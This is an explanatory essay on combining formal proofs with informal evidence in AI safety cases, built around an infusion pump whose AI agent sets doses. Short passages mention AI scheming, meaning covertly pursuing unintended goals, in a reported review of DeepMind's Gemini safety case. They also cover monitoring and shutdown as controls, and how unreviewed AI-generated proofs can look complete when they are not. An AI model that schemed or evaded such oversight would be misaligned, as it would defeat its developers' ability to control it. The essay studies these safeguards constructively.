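# Mixing formal proofs with informal evidence in AI safety arguments

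## What is a safety argument, and what can a proof contribute to it?

A safety argument is a set of claims and reasons meant to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written such arguments for reactors, aircraft and medical devices, and more recently researchers and companies have begun to write them for AI systems. The support is usually mixed. A few claims may be proved mathematically, while the rest depend on test results, data from use and expert judgment. Partial formalization means proving some of the claims formally and supporting the rest by other means.

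A safety case is a structured, written safety argument, presented with its evidence for review. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes its parts ("assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers properties such as security). The overall conclusion is called the top claim. Lower claims support it, and evidence, such as a test log or a clinical trial, supports the lowest claims. Rushby calls a step from claims to a further claim a reasoning step, and a step from evidence to a claim an evidential step. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would weaken or overturn a claim or either kind of step. He recommends that reviewers search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, because people tend to look for support for conclusions they already hold.

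*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Early cases were long narratives. In the late 1970s, British engineers considering an American reactor design had no good way to fit its computer-based shutdown system into the case, so they began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. The British defence standard on safety defines a safety case in similar terms. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and since 2011 the guidelines for airborne software have named an assurance case as one way to justify an unusual method. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can become mere paperwork, as a review warned after the loss of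 a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge that industries have adopted the method more because it seems plausible than because there is firm evidence that it works.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed applying the method to advanced AI. A developer would argue that the probability of its systems causing a catastrophe during a set period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. The paper objects that the AI versions mostly argue from a failure to find problems at the time of release, whereas engineers in older industries start building the case at the first design and continue until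 the system is retired.

### An infusion pump run by an AI agent

An infusion pump delivers fluids into a patient in a controlled way. The US regulator, the FDA (2014), recommends that manufacturers include a safety case when they submit a new or modified pump for review. The FDA asks for an argument in proportion to the pump's risk and complexity, in guidance quoted in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015).

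Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent set the doses on such a pump. The agent reads the patient's records and monitors, then sends commands. A limiter, which is a short conventional program, sits between the agent and the pump's motor. A nurse sets the most drug the patient may receive in any one hour, and the limiter reduces any command that would exceed this limit. The top claim is that the agent will not seriously harm patients in its first year. Five claims support it.

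| Claim | Support | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A. The limiter never passes a dose above the programmed limit. | Machine-checked proof | The pump runs a later version of the code than the one the engineers verified. |
| B. The limit is safe for each patient. | Clinical data | A patient with failing kidneys clears the drug too slowly. |
| C. The sensors and the pump behave as the proof's model describes. | Tests | The flow sensor reads low as it ages. |
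| D. Every command passes through the limiter. | Design review | A maintenance mode drives the motor directly. |
| E. A dose above the limit is the only serious hazard. | Expert judgment | Too little of the drug also harms patients. |

If all five are true, the top claim follows. By D, every command goes through the limiter, so by A and C, no patient receives more than the limit in an hour. By B, that amount is safe, and by E, nothing else the agent does with the pump can cause serious harm.

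Claim A concerns the limiter, and nobody in the example tries to prove anything about the agent, which is a realistic way to divide the work. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay by a practitioner of formal verification, dismisses proofs about the learned component itself because the best attempt so far was already resource-intensive for a toy problem in toy models. Conventional pump software is easier to verify. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* describes a project that translated the FDA's reference model of a pain-relief pump into timed automata (abstract machines with clocks), verified these against the FDA's safety requirements, and generated code from the model.

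### What the proof of claim A establishes

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language so that a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle can check it. The program confirms that each step follows from the proof's assumptions and earlier steps. The exact sentence that the proof establishes is the formal statement; for software, engineers also call this the specification.

A simplified version for the limiter fits in a few lines. Let *h* be the amount of drug delivered in the past hour, *s* the flow sensor's reading of that amount, *L* the limit and *d* the dose that the agent now requests. The limiter passes

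p = min(d, L − s),

and passes nothing once *s* has reached *L*. The formal statement is that h + p ≤ L. The assumptions are that the sensor is accurate (s = h), that the pump delivers exactly *p*, and that the past hour's total was within the limit before the request (h ≤ L). The proof is then short: *p* is at most L − s, and *s* equals *h*, so h + p is at most *L*. Since a new pump has delivered nothing, and no request can take the total over the limit, no sequence of requests ever does.

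The proof establishes with certainty only that the statement follows from the assumptions. Suppose the limit is 10 mg and the sensor reads 4 mg when the patient has received 6 mg. The agent requests another 6 mg. The limiter computes 10 − 4 = 6 and allows the full dose, bringing the patient's total for the hour to 12 mg. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption about the sensor was false.

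A linking premise is an informal premise that connects a formal statement to a claim about the real world. B to E are all linking premises. C and D lead from the inequality to the claim that no actual patient gets more than the limit, and B and E lead from there to the claim that no patient comes to serious harm. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* makes much the same distinction between the gap from a program to its specification, which a proof closes, and the gap from the specification to the world, which it leaves open.

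Even the proved part of a safety argument depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean, such as the checker, the definitions and the model of the hardware. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean can check whether a statement has been proved, but not whether it is the statement its author intended. The editor shows a double check mark for a successful proof even when an earlier result on which the proof relies contains a placeholder for a missing step. To find the gap, users must run another command that lists the axioms the proof depends on. For proofs that might be deceptive, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, the manual recommends comparing the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and checking the proof with several independently written checkers. Users must still trust the logic itself,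 the comparison tool, the isolated environment in which that tool builds the proof, and the human reading of the statement. They must also trust that no bug is common to all the checkers.

When the proof is about software on a physical device, the trusted base grows. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions for a verified operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. These include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The seL4 team thinks an error in the proof checker is unlikely, and advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead. The team also sees the list as an advantage, because checking a few small, specific items is far less work than checking many thousands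 of lines of code.

### Deduction, tests and judgment

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion likely, and new evidence can still overturn it. (Mathematical induction, which extends the limiter's proof to every sequence of requests, is deductive in spite of its name.)

Testing gives inductive support. If a tester sends the limiter 30,000 random commands, in the same proportions as in real use, and none gets through above the limit, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, estimates that such testing can in practice establish failure rates down to roughly that level. The proof of A covers every possible command, which testing cannot do. However, a test on the assembled pump uses the real sensor and motor, and could have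 caught the reading of 4 mg instead of 6. The proof assumes that the sensor is accurate, so it would have missed this error.

Some claims, such as E, have neither a proof nor a decisive test to support them. Experts must judge which hazards a system has. Checklists and systematic procedures help, but Rushby points out that there is no objective, external set of potential hazards from which the experts could pick the true ones.

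In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon uses this kind of claim to show why a deductive form does not remove doubt. Most safety arguments reason that the engineers searched adequately for hazards and dealt with all those they found, and so have dealt with all hazards. This reasoning is inductive, since one accident from an overlooked hazard would refute the conclusion. An author can make the step deductive by changing the premise to "all hazards have been identified", but this only moves the induction into the premise. Claim E is such a premise, and the top claim follows deductively from claims A through E because E is so strong.

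Rushby still recommends such an arrangement. He would make every reasoning step deductive and confine the uncertainty to the evidential steps, so that reviewers know what to check in each kind of step. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice. He and Graydon essentially agree about where the doubt ends up but disagree about whether putting it there helps.

The doubt is real for the pump, because a patient whose blood pressure depends on a drug can die from getting too little of it, and the agent may ask for too little. Claims A to D could then all be true while the top claim is false. The proof does not protect against this, since even a limiter that blocked every command would satisfy the formal statement. Engineers could add a minimum dose and prove that the pump respects it. But the right minimum varies from patient to patient and perhaps from hour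 to hour, so most of the added work would be clinical.

AI makes this imbalance worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as experiments, expert opinion and field data. Traditional safety cases could rely on deduction because engineers designed systems to precise specifications. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and often have no settled right answer to test it against, so their arguments rely more on induction and statistics.

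### Two views of partial formalization

Specialists disagree about what a proof of A does for the other four claims. One view is that it gives reviewers more time for them. Rushby proposed formalizing the parts of a safety case that lend themselves to it, so that machines can check those parts and scarce expert review can go where it is needed. Reviewers of the pump who trust the checker can skip reading the limiter's code line by line and spend those hours on kidney patients and underdosing. Formal work also requires people to state their assumptions, whereas an informal argument for the limiter might never have mentioned the sensor. Rushby added that theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in his own arguments that he had thought beyond doubt, though he did not know whether faulty logic is a serious problem in real safety cases.

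The opposing view is that the proof leads people to trust the other claims more than the evidence warrants. Graydon surveyed twenty papers on formal assurance arguments. Six stated or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none had substantial evidence for this. A checker processes symbols without regard to what they mean. In claim A, "the limit" is the number the nurse typed in, while the clinical data behind B may concern a limit that a pharmacist calculated from body weight. If the formal version uses *L* for both, the argument will pass the check even when the two numbers differ. Graydon therefore also rejects sending only the informal parts to human reviewers, who may need to see how the argument uses a formal premise before they can tell that the premise is bad.

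Some people who work on verified software for AI security share this worry. In *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, they warn that proofs can give a false sense of security and compare them to statistics that are accurate but misleading. In the hospital example, a committee might see "proved" beside claim A and approve the pump without asking about underdosing. Experiments would be needed to show whether reviewers behave this way, and both Rushby and Graydon called for experiments on whether formalization is worthwhile.

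## Which steps of a safety argument can be made formal?

Rushby's 2010 proposal came with a worked example. Rushby took a short safety case by the researcher Michael Holloway, for a control system with three hazards, and restated the top of the argument as three conditions:

1. The safety claim is appropriate for the system and its context.
2. The list of hazards is complete.
3. The system handles every hazard on the list, by eliminating it or by making it rare enough.

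If all three hold, the system is safe. He wrote this rule for PVS, a theorem prover, roughly as follows:

`appropriate(claim, system, context) AND (for every h in allhazards(claim, system, context): handles(system, h)) IMPLIES safe(claim, system, context)`

The rule is an axiom, meaning that the prover uses it without proving it. The words in it are uninterpreted symbols. The prover has no information about `safe` or `handles` beyond the axioms, and the proof would still be valid with `green` and `likes` in their place.

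The second condition depends on expert judgment, which Rushby brings in through another axiom: if the hazard-analysis document is good, the complete list of hazards is H1, H2 and H3. Reviewers who accept the document add `good_doc(hazard_doc)` as an axiom, and the prover then derives that the list is complete. Rushby admits that this deduction is trivial, but it is useful as a record of the document, the claim it supports and the reviewers' verdict on it.

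PVS checks the argument in seconds and lists every axiom the proof used. Some are general rules, such as how rare a catastrophic hazard must be. The rest are sign-offs that the claim is appropriate, that the hazards and their severity are right, that H1 has been eliminated, that H2 and H3 are rare enough, and that the developers built the software with enough rigour. Engineers had eliminated H1 by formal verification, but even this enters the argument as a document that someone has to accept. That person must judge whether the proof concerns the right component and the right property.

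Rushby (2013) also found a gap in the example when he returned to it in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*. As soon as he began to formalize it, he noticed that the paragraph on software development did not connect to the rest. The case gave no reason why rigorous software development affected the probability of the hazards. Human reviewers can easily miss such gaps. Rushby cites an examination of three industrial safety cases that found logical fallacies in all of them. The flaws that two reviewers found in the same case differed considerably.

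### The pump as a set of premises

The same method works for the infusion pump. Let *x* be any hour of any patient's treatment during the first year. *Model* means that the sensors and pump behave as the proof's model describes. *Routed(x)* means that every command in that hour passes through the limiter, and *Within(x)* means that the patient receives no more than the limit. *Overdose(x)* means that the patient receives a harmfully large amount, and *Harm(x)* means that the agent seriously harms the patient.

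| Claim | Formal version | Ground for accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| A | If Model, then for every x: Routed(x) implies Within(x) | Machine-checked proof |
| B | For every x: Within(x) implies not Overdose(x) | Clinical data |
| C | Model | Tests |
| D | For every x: Routed(x) | Design review |
| E | For every x: Harm(x) implies Overdose(x) | Expert judgment |
| Top claim | For every x: not Harm(x) | Follows from A to E |

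The proof takes an arbitrary hour and applies the informal reasoning from premises A to E. A checker confirms that the five premises imply the top claim. It has separately confirmed the proof of A, but has not confirmed any of B to E. The implication would still hold if the flow sensor were broken and the clinical data invented.

Writing the premises down improves one of them, E, which was originally worded as "a dose above the limit is the only serious hazard". In symbols, this is "Harm(x) implies not Within(x)", and with that premise the proof goes through without B. The prover's list of axioms would then omit the clinical data, which should alarm the engineers, because the original E contains the hidden assumption that every dose within the limit is safe. In the narrower version in the table, too much drug is the only way the agent can cause serious harm, and B is needed to show that the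 limit prevents it.

Reviewers can also use the formal version to test the effect of a doubt, though a person has to think of the doubt first. Rushby suggests attaching a switch to each premise, so that *p* becomes "unless there is a defeater for *p*, *p* holds". Suppose a reviewer realises that too little of the drug also harms patients, and switches on the defeater for E. The proof of the top claim then fails, which shows that it depends on E. To restore the proof, the engineers must add underdosing to E and find a premise that rules underdosing out, for which they currently have no evidence.

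### Where the uncertainty goes

Replacing "the team looked for hazards properly" with "the team found all the hazards" makes a reasoning step deductive but, as with claim E, moves the uncertainty into the premise. In Rushby's `good_doc` axiom, the uncertainty is now about whether the hazard document is "good", because the axiom is true only if "good" means good enough that the list of hazards is complete. A reviewer might sign the document only to confirm that the team was diligent, but the prover would use the signature to derive that no other hazard exists. This mismatch is not visible in the symbols, so the people who sign need to know what their signature means in the axiom.

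In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) argues that adding the premise "these are the only hazards" is not a trick. Any doubt is then about the evidence for one explicit statement, and reviewers can ask which method the team used, how carefully the team applied it and how well it has worked in the past. He concedes that, strictly speaking, every safety case is inductive, because nobody is omniscient.

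### Should every reasoning step be deductive?

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) turned Rushby's preference for deductive reasoning steps into a standard, under which steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Where the subclaims do not quite imply the parent claim, a side claim closes the gap. This is a further premise that needs its own evidence. In an early draft, a placeholder reading "something missing here" can stand in for a side claim that nobody has worked out yet. The finished case should be indefeasible, meaning that its writers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if the writers have examined and accepted them.

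The best argument for the standard is that inductive steps can hide missing premises. When premises only suggest a conclusion, Rushby argues, either a missing premise would make the step deductive or the step is a fallacy. The people making the safety argument should state the missing premise if they know anything about it. If they know nothing about it, the step contains a doubt of unknown size. An example from claim C is the step from "the flow sensor passed its tests" to "the flow sensor is accurate in use". One premise it lacks is that a sensor in use is in the same condition as the sensors tested. Once an engineer has written that down, it is obvious that an ageing sensor might read low, and the hospital can test old sensors.

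Rushby's second argument is based on the size of safety cases, which can run to thousands of pages, too many for anyone to hold in mind at once. Reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time by asking whether the subclaims imply the claim. An inductive step leaves an acknowledged gap between them. If the gap is insignificant, the step could have been called deductive, and if something elsewhere in the case makes up for it, the reviewer can't judge the step without checking that part too.

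Others regard safety arguments as inductive by nature. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), all the notations for safety arguments build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1950s account of inductive argument. In Toulmin's model, data support a claim by way of a warrant, a general reason why such data support such a claim. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "presumably" gives the strength of the conclusion, and a rebuttal names exceptions. For E, the argument might be that an experienced team found only overdose, and such searches usually find the serious hazards, so overdose is presumably the only serious hazard, unless the team had no clinician on it.

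The best argument for this side is that the Toulmin version lets the engineers state what they know. In the deductive version, they must assert that no other hazard exists, which they cannot establish by searching. That version also drops the words "usually" and "presumably", which indicate how far to trust the step. The missing premise in this case is only "the search missed nothing", which does not identify anything the hospital could test.

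Rushby replied that Toulmin's approach suits subjects such as aesthetics and morality, where reasonable people can differ. He argued that a safety case rests on agreed evidence about a designed object, so reasonable people should accept the conclusion of a sound argument. That seems right for the limiter but less convincing for E, because two clinicians could read the same hazard analysis and disagree about whether it was thorough enough. The deductive standard therefore looks most useful for steps like the one about the sensor, where the missing premise is specific, and less useful for E, where it does little more than state the doubt as a premise.

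Recent work on AI safety cases mostly allows both deductive and inductive steps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) counts a case as sound if its deductive steps are valid and its inductive steps pass a credibility threshold set in advance. Lee and colleagues assign a type of logic to each type of argument. An argument that outside controls, such as the limiter, restrict a system is deductive, while an argument that an AI system is no worse than some baseline is inductive or statistical. They also treat the inference from following a recognised standard to being safe as deductive. This inference is valid only with the extra premise that following the standard is enough for safety, and most of the doubt would be about that premise.

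A safety argument can be logically valid and still depend on a weakly supported premise. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The first premise was that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. The second was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The conclusion follows from the premises. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the case that used the methods of Assurance 2.0 and took about four person-months. The review found that the first premise relied partly on a weakly supported claim, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had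 supported this claim with little more than a short analogy with human employees.

The reviewers answered with historical cases of harm that did not require stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of erroneous orders and a loss of more than $460 million. The reviewers had to set their own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion, because DeepMind's paper never defined the term. The Knight loss is below that threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. A theorem prover would not have caught the missing definition, because it would have treated "severe harm" as an uninterpreted symbol.

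### Proofs and prose in one checked document

Translating a whole argument into logic takes a lot of work, and Graydon warned that it may also limit who can read the argument. An alternative is to leave the argument in ordinary language and connect it to the proofs that support it. In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai observed that safety cases mostly cite a verification tool's result as a black box. For the autopilot of an unmanned aircraft, they formalized an informal claim about one controller, ran the tool, and automatically added the tool's reasoning and assumptions to the safety case.

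*Integration of formal proof into unified assurance cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2021) puts the safety case and the proofs into a single document that the proof assistant Isabelle processes. (SACM is an industry standard for the structure of assurance cases.) The example is Tokeneer, a system that guards the door of a secure area. When a visitor presents a card, the system checks the certificates on it and, if necessary, a fingerprint, then unlocks the door. The team proved three of Tokeneer's six security requirements for a formal model of the system: that the door unlocks only for someone with valid credentials or for a guard's override, that an alarm sounds if the door stays open too long, and that only an administrator can change the settings.

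Isabelle checks these proofs and rechecks them whenever someone edits the model. It also checks the links in the safety case. If a claim cites a theorem that does not exist, or a piece of evidence is put where a claim belongs, Isabelle shows an error as the author types.

The document also records some things that Isabelle does not check, such as who carried out a proof, when, and with which version of Isabelle. More importantly, Isabelle does not check the claim that the formal version of the first requirement means the same as the English version. Foster and colleagues mark this claim as "assumed" and leave it to human review. Isabelle also does not check that the subclaims imply the claim above them. The team deliberately kept the safety argument outside Isabelle's logic so that authors could write informal explanations in it. Rushby's method does the reverse, since its prover checks the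 implication but not the documents.

Trying to prove the requirements revealed faults that earlier, less formal arguments had missed. The original specification lacked some conditions needed to prove the first requirement, including one about valid fingerprints. Tokeneer's developers knew such conditions were missing but left them out because adding them would have taken a lot of time for little extra assurance. Automated proof had since improved enough for Foster and colleagues to add them.

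The second requirement, that the door may unlock only at a time close to the visitor's permitted hours, had a worse problem. In the developers' formal version, the system's internal clock cannot advance during the operations the requirement covers, so any condition that time stay within some range holds trivially. Foster and colleagues concluded that the formal version was probably wrong and did not include a proof of it. If they had proved a statement about the stopped clock, Isabelle would have accepted the proof and every link to it.

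## How much does proving one claim raise confidence in the whole?

A theorem prover can confirm that premises A to E imply the pump's top claim, but it can't determine how likely the premises are to be true. Reviewers have to judge that, and some express their judgment as a number. Confidence in a claim is the probability a reviewer assigns to it, and doubt is 1 minus confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give two rules for a conclusion that needs several claims to hold at once. The product rule multiplies the confidences:

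confidence in all = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

This is exact if the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change a reviewer's confidence in the others. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

confidence in all ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

This rule does not require the claims to be independent. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, and it equals the sum only if no two claims would ever be false together. The result is therefore a lower bound on the probability that all the claims are true, and a negative result counts as zero. That probability also cannot exceed the probability of the least probable claim.

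### The pump in numbers

Suppose reviewers who have not thought of underdosing assign a confidence of 0.95 to B, 0.97 to C, 0.96 to D and 0.90 to E. These numbers are invented to show how the rules work.

| Situation | A | E | Product | Lower bound from doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light testing of the limiter | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.717 | 0.680 |
| Thorough testing of the limiter | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.788 | 0.770 |
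| Proof of A | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.795 | 0.779 |
| Thorough testing and a better hazard search | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.832 | 0.820 |

The proof raises A to 0.999 rather than 1 because part of the trusted base could be wrong, or the pump could be running a later version of the code. The proof adds almost 8 percentage points to the product if the code has only been lightly tested, but only 0.7 points if thorough testing has already brought A to 0.99. In the second case, raising E from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 4.4 points, about six times as much as the proof.

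Under the product rule, the gain from improving one claim is the rise in its confidence multiplied by the confidence in all the others. After thorough testing, confidence in A can rise by at most 0.01. Even a perfect proof of A could not lift the total above 0.796, the product of the other four confidences. A proof raises the total most when confidence in the claim starts low. If reviewers gave A only 0.50, as they might for a long and intricate program, the proof would double the total from 0.398 to 0.795.

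Dependence between the claims can make the total higher or lower than the product. If the same engineers wrote the model of the pump and reviewed the routing of commands, one misunderstanding about the maintenance mode could make both C and D false. The doubts would then overlap, and the total would be higher than the product of the same five numbers. A reviewer who learns that the two claims depend on the same people may also decide that the original numbers were too high. If the engineers instead had a fixed number of hours, and time spent on C reduced the time for D, the total could be lower than the product. With A proved, the total must be between 0.779 and 0.90.

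### A fragment of an AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied both rules to part of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Developers cannot test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument relies on the developer detecting any new type of AI-enabled attack and taking the model offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and the model goes offline within one day of the safety case failing. Each claim has a piece of evidence and a side claim, and the step that combines the claims has one more side claim, so this part of the argument has seven components.

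The paper first tried some illustrative numbers, with confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three claims given their evidence, and further doubts about the side claims. The product rule gave about 20% for the fragment. The sum of the doubts was greater than 1, so the other rule gave zero. (The paper also tried using language models to estimate such probabilities.)

It then calculated how much confidence each component needs for the fragment to reach 95%. If all seven components have the same confidence, each needs about 99.3%. Both rules give this result because they differ little when doubts are small. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%, and multiplying seven confidences of 0.993 gives about 0.95. The paper describes 99.3% as extremely difficult to reach for claims about future events, and the fragment is only a small part of the full case. An argument with seventy such components would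 need about 99.93% for each to reach the same target.

As the paper points out, these figures hold only if every claim is necessary and the claims are independent. In practice, the claims might not be independent, because one team and one budget might cover monitoring, revision and removal. The claims are not all strictly necessary either, since a team that revises the safety case in two days has more time to take the model offline. Under these rules, each further claim that carries any doubt also lowers the total, even if writing it down made the argument better. The required figures might be lower if several different arguments supported the same claim, or if the top claim itself stated a probability. The paper leaves open whether any practical method can provide enough confidence for the most serious harms. It wrongly states that the sum-of-doubts bound assumes independence.

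Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, returned to the same fragment and found that the claims don't need to be independent for the product rule to apply there. The revision claim is about what staff do once monitoring has detected an attack, and the removal claim is about what happens once the safety case has failed. Each estimate is therefore already conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Multiplying such estimates is exact by the chain rule of probability, and for the three claims with their own side claims it gives about 22%. Reviewers of the pump could do the same by estimating the probability of C given A, then of D given A and C, and so on.

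### The risk that the argument is wrong

The total for the pump is the confidence that all five premises are true, but the top claim could still be true if one of them were false. For example, underdosing makes E false, but the agent might happen never to underdose anyone. To estimate the actual risk, the hospital also needs to know how dangerous the pump would be if the argument failed.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the event that a catastrophe occurs and S the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

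P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S)

where P(X | S) means the probability of X if S is true. A safety report can calculate only P(X | S), because it takes its own argument for granted. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Readers think there is a 10⁻³ chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10⁻² chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, and the first is so small that the total is also about 10⁻⁵. This is ten thousand times the risk in the report. Refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻¹² would make almost no difference.

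A proof of safety is the extreme case, in which P(X | S) is zero. Ord and colleagues point out that the second term remains even when a report calls a catastrophe completely impossible. For the pump, the premises imply that no serious harm occurs, so the whole risk comes from the second term. By the product rule, the chance that at least one premise is false is 28.3% before the proof of A and 20.5% after it. If the agent would seriously harm someone in one out of ten cases where a premise is false, the proof reduces the risk from about 2.8% to about 2%. This estimate is still crude, because a false premise about the drug limit may be far more dangerous than a false premise about the sensor.

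A 10⁻³ chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher. Ord and colleagues also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis took around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of an error somewhere about 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk.

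The collider's safety case did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. But people can only observe this from a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed the problem. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the conclusion still held.

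According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail in its background theory, its model of the particular situation, or its calculations. Machine-checked proof is very good at eliminating errors in the calculations but does much less about errors in the model. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The pump's inaccurate flow sensor is a smaller failure of the same kind.

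A flaw in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. A more serious problem with the formula is that nobody knows the value of P(X | not S), as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. If it were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻² in the example above, the total would fall from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. The formula is therefore better for showing that a figure of one in a billion is not credible by itself than for estimating the true risk.

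### Can reviewers trust these numbers?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence, most of them more elaborate than the two rules above. Authors usually supported a method with a single example in which it gave a plausible answer. Only two methods came with empirical evidence, one from an experiment with 31 master's students and the other from a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway varied the examples published with the methods and got implausible results from nine of them. They had no suitable example to vary for the other three methods.

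One of their counterexamples uses a premise much like E, that the list of hazards is complete. When they cut confidence in this premise from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system is safe fell only from about 89% to 86%. The product rule does not have this fault, since a premise near zero brings the product near zero. But it has the problem of dependence, and its inputs may have no real basis. Graydon and Holloway worry that decision-makers will trust such results too much because they look rigorous.

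The 0.95 for B seems less reasonable when compared with data. B is the claim that the limit is safe for each patient, and a nurse sets the limit by hand. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that suggest dose errors occur in about 1–2% of drug administrations. Suppose nurses set a dangerous limit for 1 patient in 10,000, a hundredth of the lower rate, and the hospital treats 2,000 patients in the year. The chance that every limit is safe is then only about 82%.

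The hospital could deal with this by rewriting B as a claim about how often a limit is unsafe, and the top claim as a claim about how often patients come to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability inside the claim whenever the number matters, so the argument must justify it with evidence. Even a well-supported number may not be enough for a decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried a broader assessment on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The danger is that the agent might scheme. The checks include whether confidence in the top claim is sufficient, whether the argument's simplifications are close enough to the truth, and whether the argument agrees with outside sources.

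Another response to invented precision is to record how much evidence supports each number. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, split a reviewer's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* pieces of favourable evidence and *s* unfavourable, the usual formulas are r/(r + s + 2) for belief, s/(r + s + 2) for disbelief and 2/(r + s + 2) for uncertainty. Eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give an expected probability of 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.2, while 899 favourable and 99 unfavourable give the same probability with an uncertainty of 0.002. This method would help reviewers of claim C, who can count tests, more than reviewers of claim E, who have few comparable hazard searches to count. Herd and colleagues use an averaging rule when several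 pieces of evidence for the same claim depend on each other, but their rule for claims that must all hold still assumes independence.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply is that probability should be only one of four ways to assess a case. Reviewers also check that the argument is logically sound, search for defeaters, and assess the risk from any remaining doubts. They calculate probabilities only after the argument has passed the logical check and they have resolved the defeaters. A case with 0.01% confidence in its list of hazards would never reach the calculation, and neither would the pump case once somebody had pointed out that underdosing makes E false. The reply deals well with these extreme examples, but it is less reassuring about the reviewers who gave E 0.90 because nobody had yet thought of underdosing. Bloomfield and Rushby also do not offer experiments showing that their numbers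 are accurate.

Checking the logic first also prevents abuse of the product rule. Deleting premise E from the pump's argument would raise the product from 0.795 to 0.884, because there would be one fewer factor to multiply. But the remaining premises would no longer imply the top claim, so the logical check would fail.

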